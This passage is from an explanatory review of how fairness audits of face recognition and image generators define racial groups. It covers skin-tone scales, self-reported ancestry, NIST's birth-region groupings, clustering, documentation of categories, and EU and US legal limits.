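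Readers need the counts because authors use the word "accuracy" for different measures. Xin and colleagues give 73.9% as the accuracy for Black voters, but only their full table shows that this is precision, the share of people labelled Black who had reported being Black. Recall, the share of self-reported Black voters who were labelled Black, was 64.7%. The program labelled 20.5% of all voters Black. Correcting that share with the right recall gives the true figure, 23.4%. Mistaking 73.9% for recall gives 20.2%, which is further from the true figure than the uncorrected share.

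An audit of error rates would benefit most from publishing a sample of faces that gives, for each face, the reference label, the label the audit used, and whether the tested system got it wrong. Readers could then check whether the system does worse on the Latino faces that the labeller recognises as Latino or on those it misses, which the confusion matrix can't show. An auditor of generated pictures should draw the sample at random from the audit's output, have several people label it, and publish each person's labels, because people may disagree about the category that needs correcting.

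## Skin tone, ancestry and appearance as substitutes

A published confusion matrix helps readers correct race labels, but the categories may still be vague. Some researchers therefore replace race with something they can define more precisely, such as skin tone, ancestry, country of birth or hair type. Others keep racial categories and document how they assigned people to them.

| Method | Who supplies the label | What it can compare | What it cannot compare |
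|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone on a printed scale | Observers, or the person | Lighter- and darker-skinned people, including people in generated pictures | East Asian with White people |
| Skin tone from pixels | Software | Pictures taken in similar light | Everyday pictures taken in different light |
| Self-reported ancestry | The person | People with roots in different regions | People in generated pictures |
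| Region of birth | Official records | People from countries with little immigration | Ethnic groups within a country |
| Hair and other features | The person, or observers | Possible causes of errors | The treatment of social groups |
| Clusters of similar pictures | Software | Generators within one study | Studies that use different clusters |
| Documented race categories | The dataset's makers | The meaning of two datasets' labels | Groups that neither dataset separates |

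### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick designed his scale in the 1970s to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It began with four types, based on a patient's skin, hair, eyes and history of sunburn. He later added types V and VI to include people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. *Gender Shades* and many later audits used the six types to describe skin colour, although the scale wasn't made for that and has few types for dark skin.

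The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a ten-shade scale for a wider range of people, and Google released it in 2022. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) tested the scale on pictures of 19 people whose skin tones cover all of it. Monk, a member of the research team, approved a reference shade for each person. Five trained annotators in each of five countries (Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines) then rated every picture.

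Annotators within a country agreed closely. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the people in the pictures, was between 0.86 and 0.94 in every country. The 19 people were chosen to span the scale, which makes them easy to tell apart and could inflate the figure, but the correlation was almost as high (0.875 to 0.91) for 86,809 faces in ordinary web pictures.

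Annotators in different countries, however, gave systematically different ratings. In a smaller test, five professional photographers in India mostly gave one person a shade from 3 to 5, while five in the United States mostly chose 5 to 7. If an auditor calls shades 1 to 5 "lighter" and 6 to 10 "darker", this person's group may depend on where the annotators live. Combining the ratings from all five countries helped, and the middle rating was within one shade of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people.

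Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings per picture instead of the usual three, with two from each of five regions. They also suggest hiring annotators from the region where people will use the system, if the auditor knows where that will be. That may suit a local audit, but it makes the results harder to compare with those of an audit elsewhere.

Annotators' professions can also affect how they judge skin tone. In a pilot, dermatologists tried to judge the colour of skin hidden under clothing, as they might for a patient, while photographers judged the skin they could see.

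### Race can influence skin-tone labels

Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Skin Deep*, had 165 people in the United States mark skin tones on a continuous bar, with either the Fitzpatrick or the Monk shades printed below it. Ratings made with the two scales correlated fairly closely (R² between 0.66 and 0.72). But neither scale specifies the distance between its shades, so an auditor who converts Fitzpatrick types into Monk shades has to guess.

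The annotators agreed more about portraits than about medical pictures that showed little or none of the face. A face may help people judge the lighting, but it may also lead them to guess the person's race and choose a shade to match. In that case, skin-tone labels would include some of the racial judgment they were supposed to replace. The experiment can't settle this, because it used only 23 pictures and the medical ones showed skin diseases, which can change skin colour.

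Some researchers use racial words to label skin tones. Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 computer-vision papers with skin-tone labels and found four that did this, with labels including "Asian-skin" and "Yellows". Only nine of the 50 explained the labelling in detail, analysed its uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone. Several reduced the Fitzpatrick scale to "lighter" and "darker". Papers on skin tone can therefore be as hard to compare as papers on race.

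### Measuring skin tone from pixels

Software can measure skin colour without annotators. A common measure is the Individual Typology Angle (ITA), in degrees:

$$\text{ITA}=\arctan\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)\times\frac{180}{\pi}$$

Here L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* runs from blue to yellow. A higher angle means lighter skin. For a face with L* of 65 and b* of 15, the angle is 45°, which is classed as "light" under the usual cut-offs. If the same person stands in dimmer light and L* falls to 55, the angle drops to 18° and the label becomes "tan".

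Lighting is less of a problem in generated portraits, because an auditor can ask for a standard style. Mucher and colleagues requested ID-style portraits with clean backgrounds, then used software to find the skin and average its colour. They still warn that shadows and lighting cause errors.

In their results, the average lightness of faces that Gemini had labelled Black was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, 48.0 for Flux Schnell and 50.1 for Imagen 4 Fast. Two generators could therefore draw the same number of Black people but give them very different skin tones, and a count by race would not show the difference. Stable Diffusion's racial shares were the furthest from the census, yet it produced the widest range of skin tones, so the choice of measure can reverse a ranking of generators. The comparison of Black faces still depends on Gemini's race labels, and Imagen produced only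 172 such faces in 15,000 pictures.

### Why FairFace rejected skin colour

Kärkkäinen and Joo objected to using skin colour in place of race. Skin colour changes with lighting, varies widely within each racial group, and has only one dimension (light to dark), while race has several. When they plotted individual typology angle (ITA), a measure of skin colour, for different groups, the values did not help distinguish East Asian from White faces.

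This objection is decisive for some kinds of error. In *Face Recognition*, a talk about tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) reports that one program mistook two different men aged 20 to 35 for the same person about once in 2,700 comparisons when both were born in Korea, and once in 24,000 when both were born in Poland. A skin-tone audit would put many of these men in the same group and average their error rates, which would hide the ninefold difference.

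Skin tone is more useful when the camera causes the error. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whether a program misses a match between two photographs of the same person depends strongly on picture quality, and underexposure of dark skin is one cause of missed matches. False matches between different people occur even in excellent photographs, and may arise because the training data included too few people from some groups. An auditor studying missed matches therefore has good reason to record skin tone, but one studying false matches needs to record ancestry, birthplace or race.

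### Asking people about their ancestry

Sony's AI research division built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a dataset in which people describe themselves. It has 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). Everyone pictured consented to the use of their images for testing AI, and median pay was 12 times the local minimum wage. People can withdraw their pictures later and keep the money. FairFace relied on its pictures' licences and did not ask the people in them for consent.

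The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* shows that participants had to choose at least one region of ancestry from five (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania) and could add sub-regions such as Eastern Asia or Polynesia. Someone with a Nigerian and a Korean parent could tick both Western Africa and Eastern Asia, but a single FairFace label cannot record both. Xiang and colleagues preferred ancestry to race because racial categories differ between countries.

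Some of these answers are hard to convert into FairFace's categories. Egyptians come under Africa, although an observer might call them Middle Eastern. A Brazilian with Italian great-grandparents could choose South America, Southern Europe or both, and a Native American and a White American could both choose Northern America. No combination of boxes corresponds exactly to "Latino". FHIBE also has few pictures from Latin America and the Caribbean (about 430, or 4.2% of the total).

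The way the team counts people can also hide differences. A person who ticks only "Africa" counts in all five African sub-regions. Suppose a program makes errors on 10% of Western African faces and 2% of Northern African ones, and 40 people from each group name their sub-region. Another 40, half from each group, tick only "Africa" and so count in both. The measured error rates become 8% and 4%, which halves the gap.

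#### What FHIBE found

Gaps were much larger between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by only one. This suggests that skin tone is not a full substitute for ancestry, but part of the increase may be due to chance, because smaller groups tend to produce wider gaps. When the team combined age, pronouns, ancestry sub-region and skin tone, it got 1,234 groups with a median of nine pictures each.

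To find the groups that models served best and worst, the team compared only groups of at least ten people and corrected for the number of comparisons. Younger people, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry were more often in the best-served groups, while older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry were more often in the worst-served. Among the exceptions, the face detector MTCNN did best on women of African ancestry with type II skin and worst on men of European ancestry with type IV skin. Gender here is based on pronouns.

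Two datasets with skin-tone labels gave opposite results. Software that finds people in pictures was more accurate for darker-skinned people in FHIBE but for lighter-skinned people in FACET. Xiang and colleagues traced much of this to differences between the pictures, such as people's poses and how much of the body was visible. When they tested one detector on only the FHIBE pictures that showed most of the body, the difference between skin tones was no longer statistically significant, though that may be partly because fewer pictures remained.

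#### The price of consent

The team paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 pictures and kept about a third of them. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. That comes to about $74 per published picture, not counting the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers on the project.

Paying people also attracted fraud. The team removed 3,848 pictures that showed signs of having been submitted by someone other than the person pictured. It then checked a random sample of 400 of the remaining participants and found pictures of 14 of them (3.5%) online. A few "self-reported" ancestry labels may therefore be guesses by people who submitted a stranger's photograph. The removed pictures more often showed older people, people with lighter skin, and people with ancestry in Europe, the Americas or Oceania. The team had paid more for groups that were hard to recruit,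 including older people, which may have encouraged false claims.

### Region of birth in NIST's tests

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains how the agency uses country of birth, which is recorded with its visa and border photographs, as a stand-in for ethnicity. NIST makes millions of comparisons and cannot ask everyone about their ancestry. For its tests of searches in large databases, it chose countries with many photographs and little recent immigration from other continents, which rules out France, Britain and the United States. It grouped the chosen countries into four regions: Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia.

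In these tests, a program searches a database of about 350,000 people. A false positive occurs when it returns a match for someone who isn't in the database. Compared with Eastern European women, one program's false positives were about 200 times as common for East Asian women and about 19 times as common for West African women. The program appears to handle East Asian women far worse than West African women.

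Most of that difference may come from the database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and only 10,675 West African women. A person is usually mistaken for someone of the same sex and region, so a larger group offers more chances for error. If the risk grows in proportion to group size, adjusting for size changes the ratios to about 60 for East Asian women and 50 for West African women. NIST warns that the published rates don't carry over to other databases.

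The regions' borders are also debatable. NIST's South Asia includes Myanmar, but FairFace's workers would probably have labeled people from Myanmar Southeast Asian. In Grother's talk, which is about comparing two photographs, the South Asian group includes Iran and Iraq as well as India and Pakistan.

His figures offer a way to check such groupings, because they show how often the program confuses men from different countries:

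| Countries of birth | False matches |
|---|---|
| India and India | 1 in 3,700 |
| India and Pakistan | about 1 in 7,000 |
| India and Iran | about 1 in 54,000 |

The program classes Indian and Pakistani men as fairly similar, but not Indian and Iranian men. This supports Khan and Fu's reading of "Indian" as the whole subcontinent and counts against extending the group to Iran. The figures cover only young men and one program, and a program trained on other pictures might group faces differently.

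Birthplace is easy to record consistently, so NIST can apply the same rule to every program it tests. But birthplace is a poor guide to the ancestry of migrants' descendants, such as Americans with Korean parents. It also doesn't distinguish between groups within a country, such as Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo people in Nigeria, an example NIST itself gives. Outside researchers cannot repeat the tests with other groups because the photographs are not public.

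### Hair and other visible features

FHIBE's participants also reported their hair type (straight, wavy, curly or kinky-coily), hair and eye colour, hairstyle, facial hair, and marks such as scars or tattoos. For several features they gave both the natural and the current state, so researchers can distinguish dyed blonde hair from natural blonde hair.

These labels helped explain some errors. The face detector RetinaFace found women more reliably than men, partly because it had trouble with bald heads. Software that divides a face into parts did worse on older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair. Three face-recognition models were less accurate for women, whose hairstyles varied more. A developer who knows this can make the software handle different hairstyles better, which may help more than collecting more pictures of women in general.

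An auditor still needs to know which people the errors affect. A program that fails on tightly curled hair will fail mostly on people of African descent, and a report that mentions only hair could hide that. How features relate to race also depends on the country. Mickel notes that in Latin America, hair texture and facial structure can determine whether others see a person as Black, even among people with similar skin tones. Labels for hair could therefore reveal differences among Latinos that neither skin tone nor a single "Latino" label would show.

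### Comparing generated people without assigning them a race

People in generated pictures have no ancestry or birthplace to record. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni and colleagues (2023) compared them without giving each one a race label. They first asked image generators for portraits of people described by ethnicity and gender. Software turned each portrait into a list of numbers and grouped similar portraits into clusters. The team then generated pictures for 146 occupations, matched each picture to the nearest cluster, and compared which clusters appeared for which jobs.

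If most pictures of one occupation fall into a few clusters, the generator is producing a narrow range of people. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether an ambiguous face is Latino or Middle Eastern, because a cluster can contain portraits from both prompts. But the method still relies on ethnic categories, because the original prompts name ethnic groups and readers need those names to interpret the clusters. The clusters also reflect what the generators produce when prompted for each group, including stereotypes, and they may depend on clothes and backgrounds as well as faces. Another team that used different prompts or software would get different clusters, so the share of pictures in each cluster would not be comparable between the two studies.

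Mucher and colleagues used similar software to measure how much faces resemble one another. For each prompt, they calculated how much more alike its pictures were than pictures from different prompts. With Imagen 4 Fast, the difference was especially large for people named Nguyen (0.239), Kim (0.237) and Tran (0.219). The generator may be producing nearly the same East or Southeast Asian face repeatedly.

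Another possible explanation is the face-recognition software used for the measurement. NIST's tests show that such software often confuses different East Asian people. If it gives high similarity scores to any two Korean faces, the pictures for "Kim" will look repetitive even when the people in them vary. An auditor could check this by measuring real photographs of different Koreans with the same software.

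### Documenting the categories with CIRCSheets

Mickel's questionnaire, called CIRCSheets (from "Considerations in Racial Categorization Selection"), keeps racial categories but asks dataset makers to explain them. Its five parts cover the choice of categories, how people were assigned to them, the country or culture the categories suit, the treatment of people with several identities, and the background of the makers and annotators. Without such a record, an American team could reuse an Australian dataset and report results for "Black" people that actually concern Aboriginal Australians.

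Mickel also tested how the choice of racial groups affects a model. She used the COMPAS records of Florida defendants to train simple models on different combinations of groups to predict reoffending. Accuracy across all defendants stayed between 67.4% and 68.0%, but for Hispanic defendants it ranged from 61.8% to 64.7%. This is weak evidence, because the percentages are consistent with a test group of only 102 Hispanic defendants, in which the whole range would amount to three people. Examples like the Australian one provide stronger support for documentation.

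FairFace has no CIRCSheet. Its paper explains where the categories came from and who applied them, but not which ethnic groups belong in each, whether Afro-Latinos count as "Black" or "Latino", or what backgrounds the workers had. Kärkkäinen and Joo could easily have settled those three points by giving the workers written rules and recording where they lived. If the makers of another dataset did the same, an auditor could see, for instance, that one dataset counts Iranians as Middle Eastern and the other as South Asian. To make the results comparable, the auditor would also need to know which people in each dataset are Iranian. Documentation is therefore most useful when it includes detailed labels, such as "Iranian" or "Afro-Brazilian", and the rule for combining them into broader categories.

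## Whether audits should sort people by race

Clear documentation makes racial categories easier to compare, but it doesn't answer the objection that sorting people by race may itself do harm. Some researchers want auditors to avoid racial categories wherever possible. Others reply that people discriminate by race, so an audit that ignores race can't find the discrimination. European and American law also set different limits on what auditors may do.

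### Categories that began as ranks

Benthall and Haynes argue in *Racial categories in machine learning* (2019) that American racial categories have always ranked people. In 1790 Congress limited naturalisation to free white persons. In 1923 the Supreme Court denied citizenship to Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in Punjab, because it considered him Caucasian but not white. Later civil rights laws banned discrimination but kept the same categories, and the census continued to count people by them, partly to help enforce those laws.

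Benthall and Haynes describe a cycle. People assign races to each other, and segregation then sorts them into different neighbourhoods, schools and jobs. The separated groups get different opportunities, and the resulting inequality makes the categories seem real. A system that ignores race will learn from unequal data and reproduce the inequality, but one that uses race, even to correct the inequality, treats a social ranking as a natural property of people.

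The second danger is smaller for an audit than for a system that hands out jobs or loans, because an audit only measures. But an audit can still entrench categories by reusing them, as OpenAI's team did when it used FairFace's list to keep its results comparable with earlier work.

To escape the dilemma, Benthall and Haynes propose deriving groups from segregation itself. Software would record features related to race, such as appearance, class and national origin, and find the combination that differs most between neighbourhoods. An invented city with two neighbourhoods of equal size shows how this might work:

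| Feature | North | South | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark skin | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Low income | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Born abroad | 30% | 30% | 0 points |

The weights follow the differences, so dark skin counts 3, low income 2 and foreign birth 0. Each resident's score is the sum of these weights, and the first group contains everyone who scores at or above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 3, that is everyone with dark skin. Lowering the cut-off to 2 also brings in light-skinned people on low incomes, and raising it to 4 leaves only dark-skinned people on low incomes.

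The researcher therefore still decides who is grouped together by choosing the features and the cut-off. In a city where neighbourhoods differ more by income than by skin colour, the weights would change and the same person might be placed in a different group. Benthall and Haynes see this flexibility as an advantage, but it would make audits from two cities hard to compare.

They had not built or tested the method. It also requires knowing where people live or whom they know, and an auditor who has only pictures of faces usually lacks that information.

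### People are treated by the race others see

Hanna and colleagues accept most of this criticism but call replacing race with machine-made groups "a grave error". Race is a social invention, yet people act on it. A landlord who turns away Black applicants does so because he sees them as Black. In the invented city, a cut-off of 4 would leave a well-paid Black applicant out of the group, even though the landlord rejects her too.

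They add that a measure based on housing segregation may not suit courts, schools or employers. People would probably read the new groups as races anyway, as genetic testing customers do with ancestry results despite geneticists' warnings.

These objections are convincing against replacing racial categories, but not against using other groupings alongside them. Benthall and Haynes point out that groups with no racial name might reveal discrimination that nobody has recognised yet. An auditor who has people's addresses could look for such groups and still report results by race.

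Hanna and colleagues want researchers to ask first whether an audit needs race at all, and to collect several measures of race if possible. They cite a survey of 13 American jurisdictions that used software to predict crime. In nine of them, the software had been trained on records made while the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. Training on such records is reason enough to distrust the predictions, even without comparing error rates by race.

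Self-identified race may also change over time. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which Americans who had lost a job or gone to prison sometimes described their race differently in later surveys. Benthall and Haynes note that critics attribute this result to measurement error. If the effect is real, the race a person reports after a harm such as job loss or imprisonment may partly result from that harm, so an auditor would do better to use an earlier record.

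### One country's list in other countries

Khan and Fu warn that most datasets come from rich countries and reflect those countries' ideas of race. Labels such as "Black" spread with the datasets to countries where they mean something else, and new datasets often reuse old ones, which spreads the categories further.

Balancing a dataset by race doesn't ensure that a program works well for every ethnic group within a race. Khan and Fu discuss a program that sharpened blurred photographs and sometimes made people from minorities look White, because it had learned mostly from White faces. A program trained on balanced data might still make an Ethiopian look West African, and an audit with a single "Black" category would count that as a success.

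In *Position*, Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly against fixed racial categories in machine learning, which they call US-centred and a poor fit for Europe, where governments seldom use them. Doh's doctoral thesis, *Faces in the Machine*, sets out the argument at length and reviews 78 papers on fairness or bias from two leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Forty-five of the papers discussed fairness between groups, and 29 of those used racial categories. All 29 took a fixed list of categories from an existing dataset.

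The seven-category list can miss the groups that matter most in a given place. Doh gives the example of Roma people, who are frequent targets of discrimination in Europe. FairFace has no Roma label, so a European audit could show equal results for all seven categories even if the system treated Roma people badly. This is a strong argument for adding local categories but a weaker one for dropping "Black" or "Middle Eastern", since people seen that way also face discrimination in Europe.

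Avoiding racial categories also has drawbacks. Doh quotes public health researchers who found that when their field abandoned the word "race", nobody began routinely monitoring the ethnic groups exposed to racism. A country that publishes no figures on these groups may have as much discrimination as one that does.

### People with more than one race

Doh, who has an Ivorian and an Italian parent, considers five ways to record people of mixed race and finds a problem with each:

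| Method | Problem |
|---|---|
| One race per person, as in FairFace | Ignores part of the person's identity |
| A single "mixed" category | Groups Asian-White people with Black-Hispanic people |
| "Other" | Also adds everyone else who doesn't fit the list |
| A category for every combination | Seven races produce 127 categories |
| Several labels per person | Data are scarce, and most fairness methods need separate groups |

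With 127 categories, FairFace's public validation set would have an average of only 86 faces in each, and many combinations would have none.

Doh concludes that researchers should avoid race labels instead of trying to repair them. But her objection to giving people more than one label is mostly practical, and an audit can partly avoid it. If a woman has the labels "Black" and "Indian", the auditor can count her result in both groups' error rates. This overlap may narrow the gap between the groups, but the auditor can also publish a separate error rate for people with two or more labels. The erasure of mixed-race people is therefore a decisive objection to FairFace's single label, but not to racial categories in general.

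Doh also had two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Midjourney, each produce 30 pictures of "a mixed-race person". Nearly all showed people with medium-brown skin and curly or Afro-textured hair. She then measured how similar the pictures were to one another, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.869 for Stable Diffusion, 0.827 for Midjourney, and 0.788 for portraits of 88 real people who described themselves as multiracial. Those portraits all have the same clothing and background, which should make them look more alike, so the generated faces may be even less varied compared with real ones than these averages show.

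The experiment is good evidence of a stereotype, but Doh could only run it by using the category "mixed-race". She accepts this kind of use, and in her thesis she distinguishes between naming a category to expose a stereotype and treating the category as a fact about people when building a dataset.

### Audits by traits

Doh and colleagues want auditors to record the traits that lead to discrimination in a particular setting. *Position* lists skin tone, facial features, language and nationality as examples, and recommends choosing the traits with the people affected. For photographs, Doh suggests a scheme that also covers the eyelids, nose, lips and hair. If a beauty filter lightens skin and narrows noses, such an audit could detect the effect on Black, Latino and South Asian people without assigning each person a race.

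Doh acknowledges that the number of groups grows quickly as traits are added. Six traits with only three values each produce 729 combinations. Hanna and colleagues warn that pseudoscientists once measured faces to rank races and judge character, and that detailed facial measurements could encourage software makers to try something similar. They also insist that physical traits are not the same as race.

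Doh also suggests a method from economics, in which a formula estimates how likely observers are to assign each race to a person with a given combination of characteristics. An auditor of photographs could do something similar by keeping every labeller's vote. Suppose a system makes errors on 10% of 100 faces that all labellers call Latino, 2% of 100 faces that all call White, and 6% of 100 faces on which labellers split evenly between the two. If each disputed face counts half in each group, the Latino error rate is (10 + 3) / 150, or 8.7%, and the White rate is (2 + 3) / 150, or 3.3%. The disputed faces stay in the audit without being forced into one category. Doh worries that such exact percentages imply too much precision, but giving each face a single label is even less precise.

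She also suggests checking predictions across many overlapping groups defined by traits such as language, nationality or neighbourhood. Among the people in each group to whom a program assigns a 30% risk, for example, about 30% should experience the predicted event. This works for records with many details about each person, but a face photograph provides few.

Involving the people affected is harder to turn into a measurement. In *Exploring in-betweenness in AI systems*, Rogliano-Aubry interviews Doh about a workshop in Brussels where around twenty citizens and community workers discussed invented cases, such as a multilingual person whom a government system had classified as "Other". One group redesigned a job-matching system to reveal personal details only after matching people by skill. The participants also helped draft a charter. An auditor could use such a workshop to learn which harms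 to look for, but would still have to choose traits and labels, and few audits would be comparable if every community chose its own.

### What disappears without groups

A disparity is a difference between groups, so an auditor who does not record people's groups can calculate only an overall error rate. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together companies, researchers and campaigners, notes that methods for correcting bias also need this data if they are based on demographic groups. Khan and Fu criticise racial categories but agree that measuring fairness in practice requires some reference to groups that exist in society, and they credit audits with revealing racial disparities.

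In her thesis, Doh generated faces of Asian, Black and White women with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and tested whether software called InsightFace would recognise them as women. It correctly classified 83.0% of the women overall but only 58.5% of the Black women. If the three groups were equal in size, it correctly classified about 95% of the others, and roughly four fifths of its errors were on Black women. An auditor who recorded only gender would have concluded that the software was inaccurate for women in general.

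An audit by skin tone would probably have revealed much of this gap too. But audits by skin tone, facial traits or neighbourhood also sort people into groups, so the dispute is over which groups to use and who chooses them.

Doh asks researchers to abandon race categories "by default", but she accepts that some situations call for them. Her position is less absolute than the paper's title, which calls racial categorisation "a flawed premise". She thinks members of a group can legitimately play down their differences for a political purpose. In the 1990s, for example, some American civil rights groups opposed letting people tick several races on official forms because they feared losing political influence, although they did not believe in separate biological races. Doh mainly objects to powerful outsiders who impose a list of races and treat it as valid everywhere.

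That objection applies to FairFace, but much less to an audit that uses people's own descriptions of their race, or one that campaigners from the affected group have requested.

### Choosing groups to suit the harm

Even a good list of races may not suit every kind of bias. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) criticises researchers who treat race, gender, age and disability as interchangeable variables in the same formula. One benchmark collected 16 stereotypes, including "Asians are bad at driving", and applied each to every group, so it included sentences such as "Asians should not be in the STEM fields", which reverses the usual stereotype. A model's response to that sentence is weak evidence about the prejudice Asian people face.

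Wang asks researchers to justify their choice each time they apply a method for one kind of discrimination to another. She doesn't want a separate method for every kind, and notes that the same measure of pay gaps can work for race, gender and disability. Her argument also applies to groups within a category, because racism takes different forms against different people.

No single list of races can suit every audit. An auditor testing whether an image generator draws terrorists as Middle Eastern needs a Middle Eastern category, which the common four-group lists lack or merge with others. An auditor studying how a camera handles dark skin may not need to separate East Asian from White people.

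This approach also limits the number of groups. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced intersectionality, the idea that people can face distinct discrimination because of two characteristics at once, by comparing only Black and White women and men, and those four groups were enough to make her point. Similarly, one well-chosen comparison can show that a supposedly fair system discriminates, but a test of whether it breaks the law has to cover the groups the law protects.

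A company that is free to choose the groups could also abuse that freedom by trying several lists and publishing the results for the one with the smallest gap. An auditor can guard against this by announcing the groups and the reasons for them before the test, and by reporting results for a widely used list as well.

### Limits in European law

Doh notes that the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, permits the use of information about racial or ethnic origin only under narrow conditions, such as explicit consent or an important public interest. A "Black" label attached to a photograph of an identifiable person is information of this kind. Unlike Sony, FairFace's makers didn't ask the people in the photographs for consent, so an auditor who uses FairFace would need another legal basis, such as the rules for scientific research.

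Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited selling or using systems that categorise individual people from their biometric data in order to infer their race. The ban doesn't cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as collections of photographs. A shop that used cameras to infer each customer's race would break the law. An auditor who ran the FairFace classifier over a lawfully acquired collection of photographs to compare error rates would probably be covered by the exception.

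Both laws protect real people, so labelling invented people in generated pictures probably falls outside them. An audit of an image generator should therefore face fewer legal obstacles in Europe than an audit of face recognition.

The version of the AI Act passed in 2024 also lets developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, use sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other organisations and delete them after correcting the bias. The permission does not cover independent auditors. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to other AI systems and to organisations that use them, so anyone relying on it needs to check which version is in force.

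An audit based on faces may also carry limited weight in court. According to Doh, the EU's highest court has ruled that a single criterion cannot establish someone's ethnic origin. A claimant with only a classifier's labels would probably need further evidence, such as language, nationality or family background.

### Limits in American law

The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection limits how governments classify people by race. Private institutions that accept federal money face a similar limit under civil rights law. In a 2023 case about Harvard admissions, the Supreme Court described "racial balancing", or adjusting numbers to match the racial makeup of the population, as "patently unconstitutional".

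Mucher and colleagues argue that audits remain lawful because investigators classify people by race to detect discrimination, not to hand out benefits. Courts have long accepted similar tests in housing and employment, and New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools. The argument is especially plausible for AI-generated pictures, since no real person gains or loses anything from the label.

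Free speech law creates another limit. If a public body required companies to generate people in fixed racial proportions, it might be forcing them to express a message. The Constitution allows that only when the rule is narrowly designed to serve a compelling public interest. Mucher and colleagues contrast a 2024 case, in which a court rejected a rule that made online platforms judge whether their content might harm children, with a 2025 case, in which another court declined to block a requirement that platforms describe how their algorithms use information. An audit that reports measurements without setting a target is more like the requirement to describe algorithms than the rule about harm to children.

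Mucher and colleagues also think their prompts offer some legal protection, because the prompts never name a race and courts have accepted jobs, places and surnames as indirect evidence of discrimination. But the legal risk depends more on what a city does with the results than on how the auditor obtained them. The audit still sorts every picture by race, and a city that refused to buy any generator whose pictures differed too much from the census would be enforcing racial proportions, even if no prompt named a race.

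Wang notes that American courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to an algorithm's use of race, and a less demanding test to its use of gender. A public agency that tried to correct a bias by adjusting an algorithm's decisions separately for each group might therefore win in court if the groups were men and women but lose if they were races, even if it used the same formula and the audit had found gaps of the same size.
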